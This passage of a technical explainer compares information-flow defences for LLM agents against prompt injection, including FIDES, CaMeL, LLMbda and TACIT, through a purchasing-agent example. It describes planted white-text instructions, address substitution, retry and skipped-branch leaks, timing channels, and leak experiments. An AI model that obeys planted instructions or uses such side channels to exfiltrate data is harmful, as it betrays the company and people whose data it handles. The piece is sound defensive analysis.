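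The reader rule alone wouldn't stop the supplier's injected line from steering the agent. The agent couldn't send the contracts outside the company, but it could still mark the supplier's bid as approved, because that change discloses nothing.

The trusted-context rule alone would block both of those actions, but it would not check who receives what. If two managers have similar names and the model picks the wrong one in a trusted context, the message goes out. Costa and colleagues note that, with this rule alone, violations of the reader rule can happen only in a trusted context, so one can assume they are intentional. That assumption is generous, since they also note that models misread their users even when all the data is trusted.

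But enforcing both rules stops a simple agent from emailing the comparison to anyone, even Ben, who is allowed to read every contract in it. As soon as the agent opens one contract, its whole context becomes untrusted and stays that way.

### A second model to read the contracts

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. The planning model takes the user's request and chooses tool calls but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so a planted instruction can make it write a misleading answer but can't make it send an email.

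The planning model therefore has to handle documents it can't see, which it does in FIDES through variables. When a tool returns a result, the software checks whether each part's label would raise the label on the planning model's context. If so, the software stores that part in memory and shows the model only a name, such as `#contracts_0`. The other parts stay visible. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the software substitutes the contents after the model has chosen the tool call.

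A tool call and its arguments can then have different labels. For example, the planning model may decide in a trusted context to send a message whose body is untrusted. A looser version of the trusted-context rule can therefore let the body depend on untrusted text, as long as the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted.

The buyer's request would run as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request and asks for the contracts on this part.
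2. The contract tool returns twelve documents, which the software labels untrusted and readable by the buyer and, depending on the contract, Ben and Carla. It stores them as `#contracts_0`.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to compare the prices and terms in `#contracts_0` on one page.
4. The quarantined model reads all twelve contracts, including the white text. The software stores its answer as `#summary_0`, labelled untrusted and readable by the buyer and Ben.
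5. The planning model asks the mail tool to send `#summary_0` to the plant manager.

The planted line never reaches the model that can send mail, so the contracts don't go to the outside address. But the software also blocks the email in step 5, because the summary inherits the contracts' restrictions and nobody has released it to the manager. Blocking it is reasonable, because if the quarantined model was hijacked, it could have copied a rival's price list into the summary.

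The table compares these outcomes with those for an agent whose planning model reads the contracts itself. It uses the looser version of the trusted-context rule.

| Attempted call | Has the planning model read the contracts? | Trusted-context rule | Reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the contracts to the outside address | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Mark the supplier's bid as approved | Yes | Refuses | Nothing to check |
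| Email the contracts to the wrong manager by mistake | No | Allows | Refuses |
| Email the summary to Ben | No | Allows | Allows |
| Email the summary to the plant manager | No | Allows | Refuses |

The email to Ben goes through, but its content may be wrong. The white text could tell the quarantined model to recommend this supplier, and neither rule would block the email. In a similar example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A company could require message bodies to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send a summary of anything an outsider wrote.

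Hiding data works best when the plan doesn't depend on it. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained. "Summarise the contracts and email Ben" is data independent if the quarantined model is available as a tool. With "If any contract expires this month, open a renewal ticket", the planning model needs information from the contracts to determine whether to open a ticket. FIDES lets the planning model inspect a variable, but this raises the label on its context and may rule out the calls it needs next. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a company may choose to treat such a small answer more leniently.

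### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

FIDES's planning model chooses one call at a time. In CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system whose name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", the planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The program uses a restricted form of Python, in which the buyer's request might become:

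```
contracts = read_contracts("pump housing")
summary = ask_quarantined("Compare prices and terms", contracts)
send_email("plant manager", summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are labels and don't give the holder permission to use anything. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

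The planning model writes the program before the agent opens a contract, so a planted line can't normally add a call to it. But this doesn't protect the data that goes into the calls. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads a channel's messages, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The program would run as written and send the message to the attacker. The tag on the address shows that it came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient can stop the message.

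Writing the program in advance can also fail to protect the agent if the program lets the data it reads determine the tool calls. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call. With the policies switched off, whoever wrote the file could direct the agent.

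CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If the policy refuses the last call in a long plan, the agent has already made all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT adds a check before anything runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible steps, then tests rules about the whole plan with a model checker, a tool that searches every path through the diagram. One rule might forbid any path that sends a message to an address from an untrusted source. If the check fails, the planning model receives the path that broke the rule and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values or lists of readers can still be checked only while the program runs.

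### Two definitions of a leak

The labels in these systems follow data from one value to the next, but they are less reliable at catching implicit flows, the leaks through decisions that Denning described. Suppose the buyer asks the agent to send the current supplier "We are renewing your contract" if its price is the lowest and "Please submit a new quotation" if a rival is cheaper. The buyer wrote both messages and neither is confidential, but a supplier that receives the second learns that a rival has undercut it.

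Noninterference rules out such leaks. It requires that any two runs that start with the same public data but different secrets look the same to an outside observer. The purchasing agent violates it because the supplier sees different messages depending on its rivals' prices.

FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which means that once the agent's path, or sequence of steps, is fixed, no secret value may affect what ends up in a public place. Formally, let g be the effect of that path on the stored data. If two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must too. The definition does not cover what an observer could infer from which path the agent took. Each of the supplier's two possible messages is a fixed sentence on its own path, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy.

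Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would stop too much work. They argue that, in practice, once an agent had called a tool that can read secrets, it could no longer call any tool that might write where outsiders can see. After opening a contract, the purchasing agent couldn't look up an exchange rate on a public website, even if the query contained only the names of two currencies. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, makes the same compromise.

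That compromise is easiest to defend when an observer sees few decisions, because even ten visible yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 prices. Garby and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because leaks through control can then be efficient. An agent that turns text into tool calls fits that description well. FIDES's guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or network packet length, and its formal statement treats the model as deterministic, although model output is normally partly random.

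### Where CaMeL loses track

CaMeL does catch some leaks that happen through a program's decisions. According to Garby and colleagues, if a program tests a secret account balance and sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email because the test used a secret. They also found two less direct leaks that CaMeL misses.

One leak involves a branch that the program doesn't take, as in Denning's example of a variable that discloses a secret by staying unchanged. If a secret condition makes the program change a public variable, CaMeL's interpreter marks the variable secret. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label, so a later step can test it and send a message based on the result. Fenton described the underlying problem in 1974, which is that a monitor that watches only the steps a program takes can't label the consequences of the steps it skips.

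The other leak comes from retries. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's interpreter prompts the planning model to try again. Whether the program fails may depend on a secret, since a policy may block one price and allow another, so each attempt can disclose one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate one such bit per run. But CaMeL's outer loop carries no labels and starts each attempt afresh, so an attacker who can influence successive attempts could extract a whole secret bit by bit. CaMeL censors error messages because they could carry data from one attempt to the next, but there is no formal guarantee that the censoring is sufficient.

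Garby and colleagues also noticed that an untrusted value became trusted when a program inserted it into text, so filling in a name after "Dear" could remove the name's label. This bug is easier to fix than the retry loop, but testing attacks one at a time can't rule out others like it.

### Labels with a machine-checked proof

As a remedy, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language called LLMbda. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that researchers use to prove facts about programs. Every value has a label, as does the conversation with the model, and every rule for running a program specifies what happens to the labels. If the model's reply contains code, that code runs under the conversation's label, so code written in an untrusted conversation can't produce trusted results.

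A program in the language can copy a conversation, clear the copy, give it untrusted text to read and then throw it away. A programmer can use these operations to build a quarantined model, but the language doesn't require this two-model design, and the labels still apply if the conversations are arranged differently.

LLMbda's interpreter stops the run if a program tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Raising the conversation's label instead wouldn't help, because a run that skipped the branch would leave the label unchanged. An observer can still learn something from whether the program stopped, but no unlabelled outer loop can restart it to collect more bits.

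The main theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for both chance and unfinished runs. Let μ and ν describe how likely each visible result is under two different secrets. LLMbda guarantees that

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here Δ measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and div is the probability that a run doesn't finish, for instance because a label check stopped it. If runs fail to finish 4% of the time under one secret and 6% under the other, the distance is at most 0.05. If every run finishes, the probabilities are identical and the visible results can't be used to learn anything about the secret.

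Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the proof covers the same program that calls the model. If the proof covered only the design, the software that implements it could still have a bug. They suspect roughly this problem in systems whose rules exist only as Python code.

A strict system still needs exceptions, so LLMbda has an instruction, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. An auditor can search a program for it. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't cause secrets to leak, because it changes only the integrity label. It can still cause harmful actions. In the test agent, the planning model is allowed to write endorsements into its program before the agent reads any outside data. The two attacks that succeeded against this agent both used a task in which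 the user told it to make whatever payment a file requested. An attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the program endorsed them.

The test agent avoids CaMeL's retry loop by testing and rewriting its program on invented data until one version works, then running only that version on the real accounts. However, its tools were simulated inside the language, and Garby and colleagues list a better model of outside data and tools as future work.

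### Verdicts on small agents

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses a different test, which its example of Alice's calendar relies on. The test compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys planted text. A leak counts against the agent only if no input from the attacker could make the reference agent leak the same distinction. The paper applies this test to 25 small agents, with proofs checked in Isabelle/HOL, another program for verifying mathematics.

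A two-model agent without labels can leak private data. Its quarantined model can quote the user's private notes in its answer to a harmless question, and the plan then sends that answer to the attacker. If the purchasing agent's quarantined model reads all twelve contracts before drafting an acknowledgement to one supplier, that supplier could receive its rivals' prices in the same way.

CaMeL-style labels make this small agent secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the label check refuses every reply, including the honest one. The agent is also secure only if the attacker can't see refused requests. If an error message or public log shows the text of a refused email, the quarantined model can leak the notes by writing them in that email.

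A third agent sends the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so every message passes the label check. But a planted instruction can make the answer depend on the private notes, which leaks one bit. The paper notes that explicit secrecy accepts this agent. The paper's proofs cover CaMeL's NORMAL mode, in which labels follow data only. CaMeL's STRICT mode is meant to close this channel by labeling values according to the conditions that controlled them. The paper doesn't test STRICT mode, and the skipped branch that Garby and colleagues describe is a reason to ask for a proof before relying on it.

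A simple defence is for the software to withdraw every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never give those tools back. An agent with this defence passes the paper's test whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on a secret. The defence in effect applies FIDES's trusted-context rule to the whole context. If the software instead withdraws the mail tool after the agent reads the supplier's contract but before it opens the others, the agent can still leak whatever it remembered from an earlier task. Like any ban on reading and then sending, the defence would also block the buyer's summary, but the paper's test doesn't count this loss because the reference agent loses the same tool.

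### Who assigns the labels

All these results assume that the labels are correct when data enters the system. In FIDES, code wrapped around each tool assigns them as the agent reads the data. In LLMbda, the developer of the tool library is responsible for assigning them. For the contract store, somebody would have to write code that looks up each document's permitted readers and determines whether an outsider could have written any part of it.

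Costa and colleagues knew the attacks when they chose their labels, an advantage a company wouldn't have. AgentDojo, the benchmark they used, came without labels, so they marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks planted text there. This gave them a clear test of whether FIDES enforces correct labels, but it didn't test whether anyone could choose those labels without knowing the attacks. The experiments also hid data based only on its integrity label, and relied on the rules applied at tool calls to protect confidentiality.

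Even so, one of their banking tasks shows how hard the choice can be. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid each transaction's untrusted description but left the amount visible as trusted data. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. Costa and colleagues consider this permissible because the agent used only trusted data. But whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so in a real bank an outsider might be able to trigger the change by sending a large sum.

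A company could make a similar mistake with the contracts by labelling everything in its own document store as trusted. FIDES would then not hide the supplier's contract from the planning model on integrity grounds. If the model read it, the trusted-context rule would treat the white text as though the buyer had written it, and the agent could mark the supplier's bid as approved. Correct reader lists would still stop the contracts from leaving the company. But if a contract's reader list also wrongly included the supplier's address, because the supplier had once shared the file, the agent could send that contract to the supplier and pass both checks.

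Knowing who sent a document isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. Costa and colleagues suggest that mail servers' authentication could help label sender addresses, but a genuine message from the supplier still contains text written by an outsider. Similarly, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* points out that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it.

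Labels can also be too strict. In one of Costa and colleagues' Slack tasks, the agent fetched the full list of channels even though the user had already named the channel. The list was labeled untrusted, which lowered the integrity of the context and blocked the rest of the task. Developers who see many such failures will be tempted to relabel the source as trusted, which is safe only if no outsider can name a channel.

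The user's own request is perhaps the easiest source to mislabel, because FIDES labels it trusted and public by default. If the buyer pastes a supplier's email into the request, any instructions in the email start out as trusted as the buyer's own. A rival's price pasted into the request starts out with no restriction on who may read it.

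## Can an agent process data that it never sees in readable form?

FIDES shows its planning model a name such as `#contracts_0` in place of a contract. TACIT, a system from the Swiss university EPFL, goes further. Its agent writes programs in the programming language Scala, and confidential data enters those programs in a sealed container. Before a program runs, the compiler checks it and rejects it if it could take the data out of the container.

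Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe TACIT ("Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types") in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. They assume that the agent's main model runs in the cloud and that the company doesn't trust it, because it may obey planted instructions or be helping an attacker from the start. The contracts must therefore never enter its context. A second model, which the company trusts and runs locally, may read the contracts but has no tools.

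### How a type can prevent a leak

In Scala, every value has a type, such as text or whole number, which the compiler uses to catch mistakes. An experimental feature called capture checking adds a list of capabilities to these types. A capability is an ordinary program value, such as an open file. A function that writes text to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it can use. The type `String -> String` has no such list, so a function of that type can't write to a file, contact a website or print anything. Programmers call such a function "pure" because it can only compute a result from its input.

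The container, called `Classified`, relies on this distinction. Its basic design has three operations:

- `map` applies a pure function to the contents and seals the result in a new container.
- `aggregate` combines two sealed values into one sealed pair.
- `reveal` takes the contents out, but only for code that holds a capability called `CanAccess`, which the agent never gets.

The compiler accepts this program, which reads a sealed contract and counts its characters:

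```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val contract = readClassified("/contracts/supplier-a.txt")
  contract.map(text => text.length)
}
```

The counting function uses only the text, so it is pure. It returns a sealed number, and an agent that tries to print it sees only `Classified(****)`.

The compiler rejects this version:

```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val contract = readClassified("/contracts/supplier-a.txt")
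  contract.map { text =>
    println(text)
    text.length
  }
}
```

Printing requires a capability because printed text goes back to the cloud model. The function passed to `map` uses that capability, so it isn't pure, and the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. The model can read the error and try again, but trying to write the contract to an ordinary file would fail in the same way. A sandbox, which limits the files and addresses a program can reach, wouldn't catch this leak, because the agent is allowed to read the contract and to talk to the cloud model. The harm comes from passing data from one to the other.

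The rule also covers implicit flows, which CaMeL's labels can miss. Suppose the function prints a fixed sentence only when a price exceeds some limit. The compiler rejects it because a pure function can't print. A pure function also can't change variables outside itself, so the agent can't learn anything by checking whether one changed. Code outside the container can't make a decision based on the price because it never has the price.

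An agent might try to get around the types by returning a function that reads files after its access to the folder has ended. The compiler rejects this because the function's type would name a capability that exists only inside the block. The agent could also try to remove the list of capabilities with a type cast, which is an instruction to treat a value as if it had another type. Agent code must therefore use safe mode, a restricted form of Scala that bans unchecked casts and several other features.

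Errors are harder to control because a function could fail on purpose and put the contract's text in the error message. Scala's official *Safe Mode* documentation explains that tracking every possible error in types would be too cumbersome, because even a division by zero can cause one. TACIT instead catches errors while the program runs and turns them into values that it can seal.

### The contracts, from request to summary

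Odersky and colleagues use a similar example, in which an agent compares classified contracts and summarises what has changed. The buyer's request would run as follows:

1. The cloud model receives the request and a description of the available functions, but no contracts. It writes a program.
2. The compiler checks the program, and TACIT runs it.
3. The program reads the twelve contracts, which arrive sealed, and combines them inside the seal.
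4. The program calls `chat`, a function that passes the sealed text to the local model. The local model reads the contracts and writes the summary, which `chat` returns sealed.
5. The program prints the summary. The cloud model gets `Classified(****)`, while the buyer reads the text on a separate channel that the agent can't access.

If the buyer then asks how long the summary is, the cloud model can write `summary.map(_.length)`. The buyer sees the number, while the model again sees asterisks. The summary stays sealed for the rest of the conversation, but the program's access to the contracts folder ended with the block of code that requested it.

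The planted line reaches only the local model, which can't send anything, but it could still bias the summary. The plant manager has received nothing yet, because an ordinary mail function won't accept sealed text. The buyer can read the summary and forward it, so a person who has seen it decides whether to release it.

A newer copy of the project's documentation, Glama's *TACIT*, describes a more automatic route, in which a program sends sealed data to an approved web host and gets a sealed reply. This is useful if the company trusts the host, but any host on the approved list could receive the contracts. According to the same page, if the company sets no list, the agent's own program can send data to any host it requests. A hijacked agent could then name the supplier's server and send it every contract without breaking the seal, if the software works as described. A company using this feature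 would need to write the list itself and keep it short.

The cloud model is also handicapped by not seeing the data, because it has to write the function for `map` without being told how the contracts are laid out. A function that searches for "unit price" will fail on a contract that uses "rate per item". Calling `chat` avoids this problem when the local model can do the whole job. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same EPFL group, also lets the local model write code after it has seen the contents. This code can adapt to the contract, and the compiler checks it under the same rule, so it still can't send the contract anywhere.

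### The leakage experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a secret folder containing access keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary user tasks, some of which required working with the secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report. They paired each task with each of 10 injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were simple notes in the code, while others imitated system instructions, claimed that the secrets were only test data, or supplied Scala code for reading them.

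In another 11 trials, the user was malicious. In 5, the user asked for secrets directly, and in the other 6 pretended to have a good reason, such as being an administrator who needed to replace credentials in an emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets sealed and once with them as ordinary text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

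| Model | Type of trial | Leaks with sealing | Leaks without sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

With sealing, neither model leaked anything. Without it, 98.5% of trials were safe for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% for MiniMax M2.5. Injection trials outnumber the others by about eleven to one, so these totals don't show how badly MiniMax did with malicious users. The evidence that sealing helped Claude is also weaker than it looks from the totals, because Claude resisted every injection even without sealing and its whole improvement comes from two trials.

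Zero leaks in 131 trials doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If each trial leaked with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)¹³¹. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 0.023

so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 2.3% for each model. That calculation assumes independent trials, but the 120 injection trials reuse the same 10 injections. In the extreme case where all trials with the same injection succeed or fail together, there are only 21 separate tests, and the bound rises to about 13%.

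The type check is the better reason to expect few leaks, because it should work the same way however persuasive an injection is. But the attacks in the experiment mostly tried to persuade the model. An attacker who understood TACIT would look for a mistake in the compiler or the library, and the experiment gives little evidence of how hard it would be to find one.

### How much work the agents completed

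Sealing did not stop the agents from completing the 12 user tasks. With injections present, Claude completed 99.2% of trials with sealing and 83.3% without, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with sealing and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Claude's gap may come from their set-up, because Claude often ran past its limit on turns or time. It also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task. The gap therefore doesn't show that sealing makes Claude more capable.

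They also compared Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on two established benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| Model | Benchmark | Solved with tool calls | Solved with Scala programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
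| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Models did slightly better with Scala in all six τ²-bench comparisons, perhaps because the tools returned neatly structured data and the compiler's error messages helped the models correct themselves. On SWE-bench Lite, they solved five fewer problems out of 300 with Scala. The results are encouraging, but they only measure the effect of writing Scala. The models could read the customer records that the τ²-bench tools returned, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse they would do on data they can't see.

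Zhao and colleagues got a worse result with LACUNA. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% by writing typed Scala code and 90.0% with tool calls. They call this "on par", but a 14-point gap seems too large for that description. LACUNA also lets the model's code control the agent's loop, so the use of Scala may not account for the whole gap.

Models vary greatly in their ability to write valid Scala. A program that the compiler rejects can't do any harm, but it doesn't help the customer either. In TACIT's τ²-bench runs, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed a retry. In LACUNA's runs, the compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's retail programs and 89% of those that a small Gemini model wrote for telecom tasks.

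The check itself takes little time. Odersky and colleagues report that a typical program compiles in under a second. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking took less than 15% of the compile time for Scala's standard library. Most of the delay from a rejected program comes from having the model write another one.

### What the company has to trust

TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, the local model, the TACIT library and the software that runs the programs, but not on the cloud model. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, short enough to review carefully. Each new set of tools adds a few hundred lines of descriptions.

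Some library code has to do things that safe mode bans, such as writing to disk. Developers can mark this code `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents call it without the compiler checking its implementation. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* gives the example of a print function that requires a capability, so nobody can call it inside `map`. If a developer forgot that requirement in a logging function, the compiler would treat the function as pure, and the agent could use it to copy contracts into a log.

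Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own proof. The software has also lagged behind the design. The project's earlier documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, explains that TACIT searched programs for forbidden patterns because the compiler's safe mode wasn't ready. The newer copy adds an option to use safe mode but still labels it experimental.

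The type system can't enforce two of the requirements. The local model's server must not keep the contracts and reuse them in later answers. The company must also switch off the agent's other tools, as lampepfl recommends, because an agent such as Claude Code normally has its own tools for opening files and could use them to read a contract without TACIT.

Odersky and colleagues exclude three kinds of failure from their guarantee:

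- Timing can leak data. A pure function could run for longer when a price is high, which discloses one bit to anyone who can measure the delay. An agent that submits many programs could repeat the trick.
- External commands escape the check. If a program starts another program on the machine, Scala's types no longer apply, so a company needs a short list of permitted commands and preferably a sandbox as well.
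- The answer may be wrong. The compiler doesn't know whether the summary is accurate or whether the planted line has influenced it.

Sealing also doesn't protect the contracts from changes. Glama notes that an agent can seal any text and write it over a confidential file, so a hijacked agent could replace a rival's contract with an invented one. The company can prevent this by making confidential files read-only. To keep the agent from marking a bid as approved, the company must separately withhold the capability to change purchasing records.

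### Checking before the program runs or while it runs

The strongest argument for checking programs in advance is that a program that fails the check never runs, whereas CaMeL may have made several calls before it blocks one. The result of the TACIT compiler's check also holds for every possible contract, not only the ones in today's folder. TACIT also lets the agent use most of Scala, including functions that call themselves, while CaMeL's restricted Python doesn't let it define functions.

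Odersky and colleagues add that labels disappear once data enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. This is true of systems that label only program values, but FIDES and LLMbda also label the conversation, so their labels survive. Those labels may then block much of what the agent needs to do next. TACIT avoids the problem by keeping the data out of the cloud model's conversation.

Run-time labels are better at distinguishing between people. They can let the agent email the summary to Ben but not to Carla, and can reflect permissions that change from day to day. TACIT's published container has a single kind of seal, which stops the agent from emailing the summary to anyone through an ordinary mail function. A developer could write finer types, but the compiler can't look up a permission that the company changes after compilation. TACIT already checks some conditions only when the program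 runs, such as whether a file is in a permitted folder.

Labels also work better than sealing when the next step depends on the data. FIDES can handle the renewal ticket, for example, by letting its planning model inspect the contracts. In TACIT, the program can work out whether a contract expires this month, but the answer is sealed, so the program can't use it to decide whether to open the ticket. Someone with permission to see the answer has to intervene. VirtusLab warns that sealing too much makes an agent much less useful, and most companies would probably notice the problem in cases like this one.

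Most agent software uses Python, and Zhao and colleagues say that these guarantees don't carry over to it without extra work, because Python doesn't check types and capabilities before a program runs. Advanced types are also hard for people to work with. In *Scala 3 capabilities* (Karp, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, Mark Miller, a co-author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, wrote that every formal system for reliably checking the security of capability programs has a "terrible" user experience, though he thought type systems had done the most to reduce that burden. With TACIT, the agent writes most of the difficult code, but a person still has to write and review the library.

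A company can combine methods. Odersky and colleagues suggest putting run-time checks inside the library functions that agents call. For example, a mail function could accept a sealed summary and check that Ben may read every contract it draws on before sending it. The compiler would ensure that the agent had no other way to send the summary. They leave this combination to future work.

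## Who decides what may be released, and how much can leak through permitted answers?

The plant manager still has no summary, because FIDES blocks the email and TACIT keeps the text sealed until the buyer passes it on. To give the manager the conclusion without the contracts, a company needs a way to make exceptions and some idea of how much each exception reveals about them.

*Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of research on deliberate release, describes ordinary systems that would be useless if they never released any secret information. A statistician needs the average salary from a confidential payroll. A login page has to tell users when a password is wrong, which also lets an attacker rule out one guess. In each case, an attacker could use the permitted release to extract more than the designers intended.

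### What a release rule has to settle

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release rules by what they let out, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. "Where" includes the secrecy levels that data may move between, which for a company's agent is close to the question of who receives the data. It also includes which code may release anything. For an agent, that could be a single function outside the model.

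A complete rule for the buyer's request might let the agent tell the plant manager which supplier is cheapest and by what percentage. It would allow this once, after the agent has compared all twelve contracts, and only because the buyer has authority to share comparisons.

A rule that leaves one of these points unspecified can fail even when software enforces it perfectly. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, for its records. The rule doesn't specify which four digits or who picks them, so an attacker who can ask for different digits each time collects the full 16-digit number in four purchases.

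*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which each approval covers one exact text, sent once from one agent to one destination. The approval is also tied to particular versions of the source data and the policy, so it shouldn't remain valid after the contracts change. A hijacked agent can't get approval for a harmless summary and then send the contracts instead. But someone still has to judge whether the summary is harmless. In this system, a model that classifies text can veto a release or escalate it, but never approve one.

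### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Suppose the agent sends each supplier the same acknowledgement, "We have received your contract." A supplier that submits an ordinary contract learns nothing about its rivals' prices from this message, and it shouldn't be able to learn more by adding white text to the contract. Researchers call a release with this property robust.

Sabelfeld and Sands define it by comparing a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who also interferes. Let m₁ and m₂ be two states of the company's data that differ only in their secrets. Let O be what the passive attacker sees and Oₐ what the same attacker sees after making attack a. The release is robust if

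O(m₁) = O(m₂) implies Oₐ(m₁) = Oₐ(m₂), for every attack a

If white text can make the agent add a rival's price to the acknowledgement, the two sides come apart and the release isn't robust.

This property doesn't limit how much an agent releases. An agent that routinely mailed all twelve contracts to every supplier would satisfy it, because the white text couldn't make the leak any worse. Costa and colleagues point out that FIDES's trusted-context rule, used without the reader rule, also gives a form of robust release, although it doesn't check who may read the message.

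The buyer's summary can't meet the strict definition, because a model that has read the supplier's white text chooses the words. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a looser version, called qualified robustness, in which the designer accepts certain untrusted values and assumes that the attacker could set them to anything. The buyer would then have to decide whether to release even the worst summary a hijacked model could write. A full page of free text could contain every rival's price list. If the summary has only two fields, a supplier's name and a percentage, the worst outcome is that both are wrong, plus whatever information the model could encode in them.

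### How many bits fit in an answer

A model that must pick one of N possible answers can convey at most log₂ N bits with each choice. A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 16 options at most 4. The buyer's two fields hold one of 12 names and a percentage. If the percentage is a whole number from 0 to 99, there are 1,200 possible combinations, which can carry at most about 10.2 bits.

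This limit holds even if the attacker controls the model completely, as long as other software rejects any answer outside the list. That software must also allow only one spelling and punctuation for each answer, since a hijacked model could encode data in the variations. Failing to reply counts as an answer too, so a model that can answer yes, answer no or fail to reply can convey log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6.

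FIDES builds these limits into its labels. When the planning model questions the quarantined model, it specifies the type of answer it wants, and the software lets the quarantined model generate only text that fits. Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

The label records the answer's type along with its confidentiality and integrity. A company can then write a policy that lets an untrusted yes/no answer, but not untrusted free text, influence a consequential action.

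However, many small answers can together reveal a whole secret. If an agent may ask any yes/no question about a 128-bit encryption key, it can ask for one bit at a time and have the whole key after 128 answers. How much leaks also depends on which questions the agent may ask. If it could only ask "Is this guess the key?", 128 answers would normally rule out just 128 of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a similar equality test, which can eventually reveal the whole secret, but far more slowly than a direct question.

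FIDES's type labels don't record how many answers a conversation contains. When the software combines two labels, it keeps the larger type, and two yes/no answers combine to give yes/no again. A conversation containing 128 such answers could therefore have the same type label as a conversation containing one. To stop the key from leaking, a company would also need software outside the model that sets a budget for each secret, subtracts the capacity of every answer and refuses further questions once the budget runs out. This software would have to keep the total between sessions, because an attacker can read data in one session and send it in another, as happened in the attack that beat *Bounded Agents*. It should also treat recipients who might share their answers as one recipient.

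A budget in bits measures how much information gets through, without accounting for how important it is. A single bit can tell a supplier that it is about to lose the contract, or can approve that supplier's bid if a policy lets an untrusted yes/no answer decide.

### How an average can reveal a salary

Statistics seem safer to release because each one describes a group. Suppose a personnel agent may give the average salary of any team but never an individual's salary. A team of ten earns £52,000 on average. One person leaves, and the remaining nine earn £50,000 on average. Anyone who has seen both figures can calculate what the leaver earned:

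10 × £52,000 − 9 × £50,000 = £520,000 − £450,000 = £70,000

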